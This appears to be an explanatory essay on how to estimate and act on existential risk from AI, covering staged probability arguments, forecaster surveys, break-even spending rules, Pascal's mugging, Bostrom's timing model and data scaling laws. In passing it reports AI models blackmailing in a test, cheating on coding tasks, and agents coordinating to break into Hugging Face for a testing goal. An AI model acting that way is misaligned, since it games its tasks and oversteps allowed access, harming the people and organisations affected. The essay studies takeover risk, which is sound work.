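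Yudkowsky named this kind of mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes his account of its three parts. People update too little after each stage, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost any event look improbable.

Carlsmith described his total as a lower bound, since a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. He also redid the estimate with three premises instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was already used to the old figures and tried to make the new ones consistent with them. In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter with a higher estimate still guessed that the multiple-stage problem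 was the main difference between their method and Carlsmith's.

Some forecasters have given both a probability for each premise and an estimate of the overall risk, and the probabilities don't always multiply to the overall estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave probabilities that multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. A panel of superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate prediction, also assessed the six premises. Their median answers multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Some mismatch is normal for the panel, because multiplying a group's medians is a rough procedure, but in both cases the product was lower than the overall estimate.

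It is just as easy to overestimate the risk as to underestimate it. A detailed story about how AI takes over can sound likely because each step follows from the last, even though every added step makes the whole story less probable. Some events do require many conditions, and Carlsmith points out that using very few premises, or guessing the conclusion's probability directly, can hide how many things have to go wrong.

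Bates draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics in *Dissolving AI Risk*. He argues that when people are unsure about each of several conditional probabilities, low-risk worlds are more common than they realise. For example, suppose each of four premises has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal chances. The average risk is 6.25%, the same as if every premise had a probability of 50%. But one low figure brings the risk down to about 7% even if the other three are high, and the median world has two low figures and a risk of 0.8%. Only one world in sixteen has four high figures, which give a risk of 66%.

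So most of the possible worlds in this example are fairly safe, and most of the expected danger comes from a few that are not. The overall probability of catastrophe is still 6.25% for someone who can't tell which world they are in, but the uneven risk makes it more valuable to find out.

### The dispute over 2.6%

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. The exchange is useful because the blogger gave a number for each of five ways in which humanity might escape, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

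- People never build superintelligent agents: 10%.
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough by default: 70%.
- Better alignment methods solve the problem: 70%.
- A near miss alarms people, and they shut the systems down: 60%.
- The systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity: 20%.

Multiplying the chances of failure gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. Almost none of this optimism comes from doubt about whether AI will become powerful. The two alignment stages cut the risk by a factor of eleven. The total would rise only to 2.9% if the blogger thought superintelligence was certain, and would fall to 1.4% if he gave it a 50% chance.

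Harms argues that the estimate contains all three parts of the fallacy. He objects most to a remark that an "outside view" of each step leaves considerable uncertainty. An outside view judges a case by general experience instead of its details, and he thinks it makes no sense to use one deep inside a chain of very specific suppositions. In his example, someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century, because 99% feels modest, which implies a 63% chance that everyone dies. The way the calculation divides up the time is not a good enough reason to believe that figure.

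His example is also a warning to pessimists, because dividing survival into stages makes catastrophe look likely, just as dividing catastrophe into stages makes it look unlikely. Cappelen and colleagues come close to dividing survival this way when they argue that small risks will accumulate over thousands of years. They reason that growing capabilities keep creating new dangers, but their conclusion depends heavily on whether the yearly risk persists or shrinks as people learn to manage it.

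Bentham's Bulldog had already defended himself against this charge. He grants that reasoning in stages can mislead, but replies that people also forget to multiply the probabilities, and that "errors are possible in both directions". He says he explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe had failed. He contrasts his case with the forecaster Nate Silver's early argument against Donald Trump's candidacy, which relied on Trump having to pass a series of stages. A candidate who had passed the first three would very probably pass the rest, but an AI that ordinary training has failed to align might still be alignable by better methods.

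That is a fair reply, but the two alignment stages are less separate than the numbers imply. If ordinary training fails, one likely reason is that alignment is harder than people thought, which would also make the better methods less likely to work. If the blogger had lowered those methods' chance of success from 70% to 40%, the total risk would have doubled to 5.2%. The disagreement about method therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about two here. Getting from 2.6% to anywhere near MIRI's 90% would require very different views about alignment itself.

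Other routes to disaster also matter, and Harms lists deliberate misuse, a single rogue system among many safe ones, gradual loss of control through competition, and dangers that nobody has thought of. The blogger had put misuse and other AI disasters at about 8%, so his 2.6% was not an estimate of the total risk from AI. Harms had also criticized the blogger for relying on training from human ratings alone, but corrected this after confirming that the blogger had meant ordinary alignment methods in general.

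Harms also objects that the blogger's low total can't be a reason against a worldwide ban, because the blogger counted such a ban as one way that people might never build superintelligence. The same objection applies to every estimate in this dispute. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and suggest that the probability of doom under a particular safety strategy may be more useful for decisions than a single overall figure.

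*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but disputes that it is nearly certain, arguing that the book's reasoning fits any probability from 10% to 90%. A commenter replied by asking for the last digit of the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 139. The digit must be 0, because one of the numbers is 10, but someone who hadn't noticed this might think it reasonable to give each digit a 10% chance. A middling probability may only mean that someone hasn't worked out the answer. But anyone can check this arithmetic in a minute, and nobody has a comparably short proof about what a superintelligence would want.

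### What do forecasters actually disagree about?

Published estimates of the risk cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at 0%, Paul Christiano at about 50% and Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. The evidence suggests that doubts about data and compute don't explain most of this disagreement. If they did, the optimists would be the people who expect AI to stall.

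Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Many of these experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of the safety literature. The experts surveyed fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, so they disagreed more about control than about how far the technology will advance.

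Worried people are more likely to study AI safety, so the link between familiarity and worry doesn't show that learning about the subject makes people worried. Carlsmith similarly says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it.

AI Impacts runs the largest survey in the field, which asks thousands of researchers when they expect advanced AI and what risks they see. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* quotes results in which the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061, and a tenth said 2026. Because the median date falls before 2070, we could read it as a probability of a little over half that the technology arrives by then. Using 55% in Carlsmith's calculation lowers the estimated risk from 5.1% to 4.3%.

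The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, has tested more directly why informed people disagree. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in the summer of 2022 found large disagreements between specialists and generalist forecasters about the main threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, FRI ran a follow-up, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", in which 22 specialists and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century worked together to find out why (FRI, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*).

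The participants, some concerned and some sceptical, looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. Each then forecast the risk assuming a given crux had turned out one way or the other. The data accompanying *adversarial-collab*, FRI's code for the study, record these forecasts for each participant.

The change a crux can be expected to make to a forecast is limited, because a consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold under each outcome, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and would raise it to 5% if some worrying event happened by 2030. If the sceptic gives that event a 10% chance, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen and that their estimate should fall slightly, to about 0.56%.

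The exercise didn't bring the camps together. The journalist Dylan Matthews concludes that the gap isn't explained by missing information or a lack of contact with opposing views, because the study gave participants plenty of information and contact and would otherwise have changed their views much more. This counts against the simplest reading of Field's result, that sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments. But 22 people is a small sample, and a few weeks may not be long enough to change someone's worldview. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, refers in its subtitle to the limits of this kind of collaboration.

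According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some of the sceptics thought there was a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, so part of the disagreement is about speed. Shortages of data and compute could delay AI's arrival, but a sceptic might instead expect AI to arrive soon and take a long time to overpower anyone.

The superforecasters who went through Carlsmith's six premises mostly took the latter view:

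| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

They were more confident than Carlsmith that people would be able to build APS systems by 2070, and more pessimistic about alignment. Their total was lower because they thought that people would contain the damage, that humanity would keep control even after a trillion-dollar disaster, and that losing control might not be an existential catastrophe. Replacing their 5% for disempowerment with Carlsmith's 40% raises the product of their figures eightfold, while replacing their 80% for feasibility with his 65% lowers it by about a fifth.

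The wording of the question matters, though. When asked about artificial general intelligence instead of APS systems, the same superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that it would arrive by 2070. Even if it did, they put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%. If they were certain the technology would arrive by 2070, their risk estimate would still be far closer to Carlsmith's than to MIRI's.

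Individual reviewers of Carlsmith's report differed even more. The last column of the table below shows roughly what each reviewer's estimate of the risk would be if APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070. It is the reviewer's overall estimate divided by their figure for feasibility.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Overall risk by 2070 | Risk if feasibility were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
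| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad almost agree about feasibility, but their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than three million. Thorstad put the probability of alignment difficulty at 0.1% and of disempowerment at 0.5%. No discovery about training data or chips could reconcile their estimates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected advanced AI to take longer, but he also thought that people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, so even if he were certain about feasibility, his estimate of the risk would rise only to 2%.

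The exception is David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, who put the chance that dangerous systems are feasible at just 10%. But he thought that if they were built and deployed, they would very probably do great damage and then disempower humanity. Evidence that developers can overcome the limits on data and compute could raise his estimate of the risk tenfold, while certainty about any other premise would raise it at most about threefold.

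## Must the premises be probable, or is a non-negligible chance enough?

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report put the risk anywhere from 0.00002% to 65%. Whether anyone has to settle that disagreement depends on what they want the argument to show. People use it to support three different conclusions:

1. An existential catastrophe is likely.
2. The risk of one is substantial, meaning at least a few percent.
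3. The risk is worth paying to reduce.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the first. Carlsmith's estimate and the surveys of AI researchers support the second. The third is about what to do, and someone can accept it even if they put the risk well below 1%.

Only the first conclusion requires every premise to be probable. A chain of premises can't be more probable than its least probable link, so if the conclusion is to exceed 50%, every premise has to exceed 50%. An argument with five equally probable premises needs about 87% for each, and MIRI's "upward of 90%" would take about 98% for each. By comparison, five premises at 55% give a risk of 5%. One premise can even be very doubtful: if it has a probability of 5% and the other four have 80% each, the risk is still 2%. (These are conditional probabilities, as in Carlsmith's calculation.)

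Showing that computing power will probably stop growing too soon is a good objection to a forecast of likely doom, but the risk may still be substantial.

MIRI's conditional claim, that everyone dies *if* anyone builds a superintelligence, avoids the premises about data and compute, but it needs near-certainty about goals and power. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't justified that certainty. The three have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book supports its claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" mostly with parables. The book's online supplement does list bad behaviour by real models, such as blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks.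 Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, so they count against the idea that AI has alien motives. They also reject the claim that developers will get only one try. They argue that AI will pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, it can't simply be switched off but can't take over the world either, and that people can find and correct faults during that stage.

The point about human vices isn't very reassuring, since a superintelligence with a human blackmailer's motives would still be dangerous. The point about the middle stage is better, but it assumes that the faults of weaker systems will be visible and will resemble those of stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues also say that people rarely, if ever, catch an AI plotting to kill everyone. That is still true, but the evidence has become more worrying since they wrote. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's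 agents coordinated to break into the AI company Hugging Face in pursuit of a testing goal, as the newsletter Big Technology recounts.

Suppose a reader accepts the whole essay and cuts their estimate from 90% to 5%. They have given up the first conclusion, but the second still holds, and 5% may be more than enough to support the third.

### The break-even rule

A measure is worth taking when

reduction in probability × loss avoided > cost.

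To apply the rule to public spending, we need to put a price on lives. American agencies work one out from what people pay to avoid small risks, for example by comparing wages in safe and dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each give up $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and $10 million is a typical American value.

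Extinction would kill all 330 million Americans. Cutting its probability by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000, prevents 33,000 expected deaths, a benefit worth $330 billion. The calculation leaves out people in other countries and anyone not yet born.

The rule depends on how much a measure *reduces* the risk. Spending money on a 20% risk is pointless if nothing can lower it, whereas a programme that would halve a 0.5% risk is worth about $8 trillion. The size of the risk still matters, because no measure can remove more risk than there is.

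Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and propose a set of American measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these measures would cut the risk over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They cautiously value a life at only $7 million and discount the benefit by 7% a year, as if the government paid everything at the start and got nothing back until the tenth year. The benefit still comes to $646 billion, about $517 billion of which goes to Americans already alive. With figures they consider more reasonable, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

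Most of the money would go on pandemics, and up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000.

Nobody has measured the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley judge that, in an enormous set of imagined worlds that match everything we know about ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. They call this a low bar, and it probably is for pandemic measures such as better protective equipment and early detection of new pathogens. For AI the effect is harder to judge, because research on controlling AI can also make AI more useful and so speed up its development. A sceptic who thinks safety research achieves nothing, or makes things worse, can reject the calculation without disputing any estimate of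 the risk.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. They think the usual appeal to the trillions of people who might one day live "overshoots". If it would be an overwhelming loss for those people never to exist, governments should accept extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. For example, they could cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Voters would never keep such a government in office. The case based on people now alive requires much smaller sacrifices, and Shulman and Thornley think acting on it would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

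### How small is too small to spend on?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of advanced AI as given and asks what share of national income to spend on making it safer. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up roughly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head.

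How much of that to spend depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In his baseline case, AI brings a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

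But if the initial risk is only 0.1%, the best share is zero, because even the first dollar does too little good. With Jones's other baseline figures, the formula gives a break-even risk of about 0.24%. So a risk can be above zero and still too small to justify spending, but the cut-off here is far below any ordinary meaning of "probable".

The cut-off also depends on how effective the spending is, and almost nobody has data on that. Jones ran ten million simulations with figures drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%. Those percentages depend on the ranges he chose and don't measure how likely spending is to be worthwhile. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

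It's also hard to picture a research programme that could absorb 15.8% of American GDP, or more than $4 trillion a year. The figure makes more sense as a limit on the total worthwhile sacrifice, including income lost because companies develop AI more slowly. Even if the risk is below the cut-off for average spending, a few unusually cheap and effective measures could still be worthwhile.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

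Critics sometimes compare the case for reducing existential risk to *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment Yudkowsky named in 2007. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay you tomorrow with any benefit you like. You think he is lying. But if you decide by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, he can promise a benefit so large that you should hand over the wallet even if there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is honest. This reasoning has gone wrong somewhere, and a sceptic may suspect that arguments about human extinction go wrong in the same way.

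One solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and puts his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. One difficulty, which the philosopher Petra Kosonen discusses, is that we can describe any outcome so precisely that its probability falls below the threshold.

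Hayden Wilkinson argues against discounting small probabilities in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Imagine that you are sure of some benefit, and someone offers to swap it for a 99% chance of a benefit a thousand times greater. That looks like a good trade. They then offer the same terms again and again. After 2,000 trades, the prize is unimaginably large, but your chance of getting anything is about one in 500 million. To avoid ending up there, you would have to refuse one of the trades, even though its terms are the same as those you just accepted.

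If the risk from AI is a few percent, the case for reducing it doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. A risk of 5% is 500 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, which is itself a very high bar for taking a risk seriously. People routinely act on smaller chances, and few doubt that wearing a seat belt is reasonable. Shulman and Thornley calculate that an American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

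A critic can answer that the relevant probability is the reduction in risk, which is much smaller than the risk itself. In the $330 billion example, the reduction is one in 10,000, exactly Buffon's threshold, and one researcher or donor would make far less difference than that. But the same is true of one aircraft inspector or one vaccinated child. If everyone ignored their own contribution because it was tiny, nobody would do the work that might together lower the risk by several percentage points. Kosonen considers such collective cases in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, where she argues that discounting small probabilities does not refute longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most.

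Leaving out future generations also removes the unbounded payoff that Pascal's mugging relies on. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans now living are worth $3.3 quadrillion. By the break-even rule, a one-in-two-quadrillion reduction in the risk of extinction is therefore worth $1.65, so we don't need a special theory of tiny probabilities to avoid being swindled.

David Thorstad raises a different problem in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose that each century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

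*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only four more centuries' worth of value. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk adds *f* times the value of one century, however high the risk is. Even removing all of it adds only one century's worth, because people who survive this century still face the same danger in every later one. So a very pessimistic view of the risk makes the long-run value of reducing it smaller than people expect. To get an astronomical value, supporters must also claim that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

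Thorstad's result seriously challenges arguments that rely on trillions of future people. It weakens the $330 billion figure much less, because that calculation counts only people who are already alive, and whether humanity dies out in 2400 makes no difference to how long they live.

### Numbers that nobody can check

All of these calculations use a probability that somebody has to estimate. In their newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of a species building a superintelligence. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI catastrophes. Forecasters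 are left with their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes speculation look like measurement.

A good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because it is very hard to test anyone's skill with rare events. Suppose two forecasters consider the same hundred possible disasters, and one gives each a 1% chance while the other gives each a 0.1% chance. If the first is right and the disasters are independent, there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case the second forecaster would look better despite being wrong by a factor of ten.

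Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on grounds of legitimacy that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a controversial guess that reasonable people reject isn't good enough. They favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Big Technology took a similar view of the numbers in September 2026, calling the risk that AI kills humanity "completely unquantifiable", but added that it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely.

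Carlsmith's reviewers gave widely differing estimates, which supports the objection that such estimates are unreliable. It would be absurd to make a safety budget depend on whether the risk is 3% or 6%. But the break-even rule often requires less precision than that. Shulman and Thornley write that it "often suffices that the risks exceed some low value". If a measure is worth its cost at a risk of 0.03%, someone whose estimate ranges from 1% to 20% can support it without narrowing that range. Unreliable estimates become a problem when the range includes the threshold, as it does for a reader who takes both Thorstad's figure and Kokotajlo's seriously.

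In the essay's discussion on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, a reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or that they would increase the danger. The reader did not conclude that governments should restrict AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can still rely on the argument about legitimacy, which doesn't depend on any estimate. It is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant, since a grant imposes nothing on people beyond the taxes that pay for it.

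In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander gave the name *safe uncertainty fallacy* to the reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that existential risk from AI is one distant possibility among many, and that society should "take the plunge".

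Alexander considers three ways to strengthen this argument and rejects each. The first is that extinction is unlikely because no earlier invention has caused it. Alexander replies that someone could just as well compare AI to the successive human species, each of which was more intelligent than the last and replaced it, and that Cowen hadn't explained why one comparison was better. The second is that extinction has a 1% chance because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. Alexander replies that if a hundred-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, we could list dozens of things the aliens might want, but a longer list wouldn't make us any safer. The third is that we should assume a danger is absent until someone proves it exists. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, which was true only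 because nobody had yet studied the question.

He is right that none of these supports a low estimate. He then goes too far by saying that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%. Total uncertainty about whether AI will kill everyone, leave life much as it is or make everyone rich can't justify 50% for each of these, because they exclude one another and the total would be 150%. The answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, which is the same fault that he found in the list of a hundred outcomes. Ignorance alone doesn't justify a high estimate of the risk either. (Alexander's own estimate, 33%, comes from having thought about the question at length.)

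A better argument for Cowen is that if nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a new technology, nobody can foresee those of restricting it either. That makes it harder to claim that a particular restriction would reduce the risk, though it doesn't make the risk smaller.

### What waiting costs

The drawbacks counted under the rule include the benefits that people give up. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom argues that these benefits could be so great that people now alive should accept considerable risk. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because the patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness and ageing, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths.

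His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that successful AI would keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it now raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33%.

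A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. When Bostrom includes that option, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He prefers moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers would learn most once they could study the actual system. This requires developers to keep the system contained during the pause, and many people who worry about AI doubt they can.

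This model overstates the harm of the first few years of delay. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. If AI carries a 10% risk now, a year's delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 2.2 percentage points. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.75% of the world's population each year. At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.6 points. The difference arises because deaths are concentrated among the old, whereas the model spreads them evenly. Long delays would still deprive most people now living of their chance at a longer life.

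The paper takes a *person-affecting* view, on which only the interests of existing people count, and critics objected mainly to this. Zvi Mowshowitz collects several replies in *AI #156 Part 2* and adds his own. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could gamble with their neighbours' children for a chance at immortality. Oliver Habryka pointed out that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on slim hopes of living forever, and humanity might not have survived. Jan Kulveit argued that ordinary people want things that life-years don't measure, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Mowshowitz also cites a poll in which most respondents would accept a risk of less than 1%.

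Bostrom replied, in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, but that it might form part of a more plausible view and it was worth working out what each part implies. That approach is reasonable, but it means the 97% shouldn't be quoted as the risk Bostrom thinks society should take. A separate essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

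Shulman and Thornley, Jones, and Bostrom all leave future generations out of their calculations, yet the first three recommend more caution and Bostrom recommends less. They reach different recommendations because they ask different questions. Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer when AI is coming anyway, while Bostrom asks how long to delay it. Jones had also found in an earlier paper that if AI greatly reduces mortality, fairly large risks can be worth taking. These conclusions are compatible, because if a successful outcome is worth 1,400 years of life, making success more likely is worth more too. Bostrom's calculation is therefore an argument against long delays, but it strengthens the case for safety research that doesn't cause them.

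### Different thresholds for different actions

An action that removes a fraction *f* of the risk breaks even when the risk equals the action's cost divided by (*f* × $3.3 quadrillion). The table applies this to several actions, again counting only Americans. The $10 billion for research is Shulman and Thornley's figure, but the other costs and all the fractions are invented to show how the threshold changes.

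| Action | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $10 billion | 1% | 0.03% |
| Testing, audits and liability rules | $500 billion | 5% | 0.3% |
| Twenty-year worldwide halt, counting only lost income | $28 trillion | 50% | 1.7% |
| The same halt, if AI would have prevented a tenth of deaths | $88 trillion | 50% | 5% |
| The same halt, if AI would have prevented half of deaths | $328 trillion | 50% | 20% |

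The $28 trillion is about one year of American GDP, spread over the twenty years. The last two rows add the lives that better medicine would have saved, based on about three million American deaths a year. On these figures, someone who puts the risk at 1% should support research and regulation but oppose a halt. At 10%, the case for a halt depends on how much AI would have improved medicine. MIRI's estimate of 90% would justify a halt in every row, although lifespans of 1,400 years would raise the threshold for a halt well above 20%.

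A halt may reduce the risk by less than the assumed 50%. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. Some countries might cheat and continue in secret, or exempt their armed forces, so that the work moves to people who are less careful and less accountable. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, and progress might be dangerously abrupt once the pause ended. Enforcement could also require surveillance that continues after it is no longer needed. If such effects removed four-fifths of the benefit, the halt would reduce the risk by 10% instead of 50%, and the thresholds in the last three rows would be five times as high. In the final row, the halt would then be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 99%.

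Doubts about data and compute affect the case for each of these actions differently. They directly weaken the case for safety research, because the government spends the $10 billion whether or not extremely powerful AI ever arrives. Much of what a halt would give up depends on the same premise as the danger, since the AI that might cure most diseases is also the AI that might kill everyone. If a chip shortage makes such AI half as likely, it halves both the risk and the medical benefits that a halt would be expected to give up. The other costs of a halt stay the same, such as inspections, idle data centres and the income people would have earned from weaker AI. Whether a halt is worth those costs still depends on how likely extremely powerful AI is, but whether it is worth giving up the cures depends mostly on how such AI would behave.

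## Is training data running out, and would that stop progress?

Researchers have a formula for what a shortage of text does to a language model, so we can start with arithmetic. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a curve to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

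*L* is the *loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next token. To measure it, software takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithm of that probability over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. The three terms on the right add up to the loss:

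- *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain how a stranger will finish a sentence.
- *A*/*N*ᵅ is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters.
- *B*/*D*ᵝ is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens.

The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its loss should be about

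1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

If we make the model ten times larger and keep the same text, the middle term falls to 0.038. Even an infinitely large model, with no middle term, would have a loss of 1.85, because the data term doesn't depend on *N*. More text lowers this minimum, but slowly, since ten times the text removes a little under half of the data term. At 300 trillion tokens, the data term is about 0.04.

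A data term of 0.163 means that the model assigns, on average, about 15% less probability to the right token than it would after training on unlimited text. With 300 trillion tokens of training text, the difference is under 4%.

The constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, fitted the formula again in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They used 240 of the original results, which they recovered from the position and colour of the dots on a chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the Chinchilla team confirmed, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. Their constants include *E* = 1.82, *B* = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

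| Training text | Data term, published constants | Data term, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 0.16 | 0.075 |
| 15.6 trillion tokens (Llama 3.1) | 0.083 | 0.031 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 0.036 | 0.011 |

On the corrected figures, going from 300 trillion tokens to unlimited text would lower the loss by only about 0.01. But the standard error of *E* alone is 0.03, so we can't use the formula to work out how much avoidable error would be left at 300 trillion tokens. The formula also extrapolates far beyond the data here, since 300 trillion tokens is about 600 times the most text that any model in the original experiments was trained on.

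A small change in loss can also come with a large change in ability. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most of the web isn't mathematics, so a model could go from failing olympiad problems to solving them while its average loss barely moved. The floor on loss therefore doesn't set a limit on what a model can do.

### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

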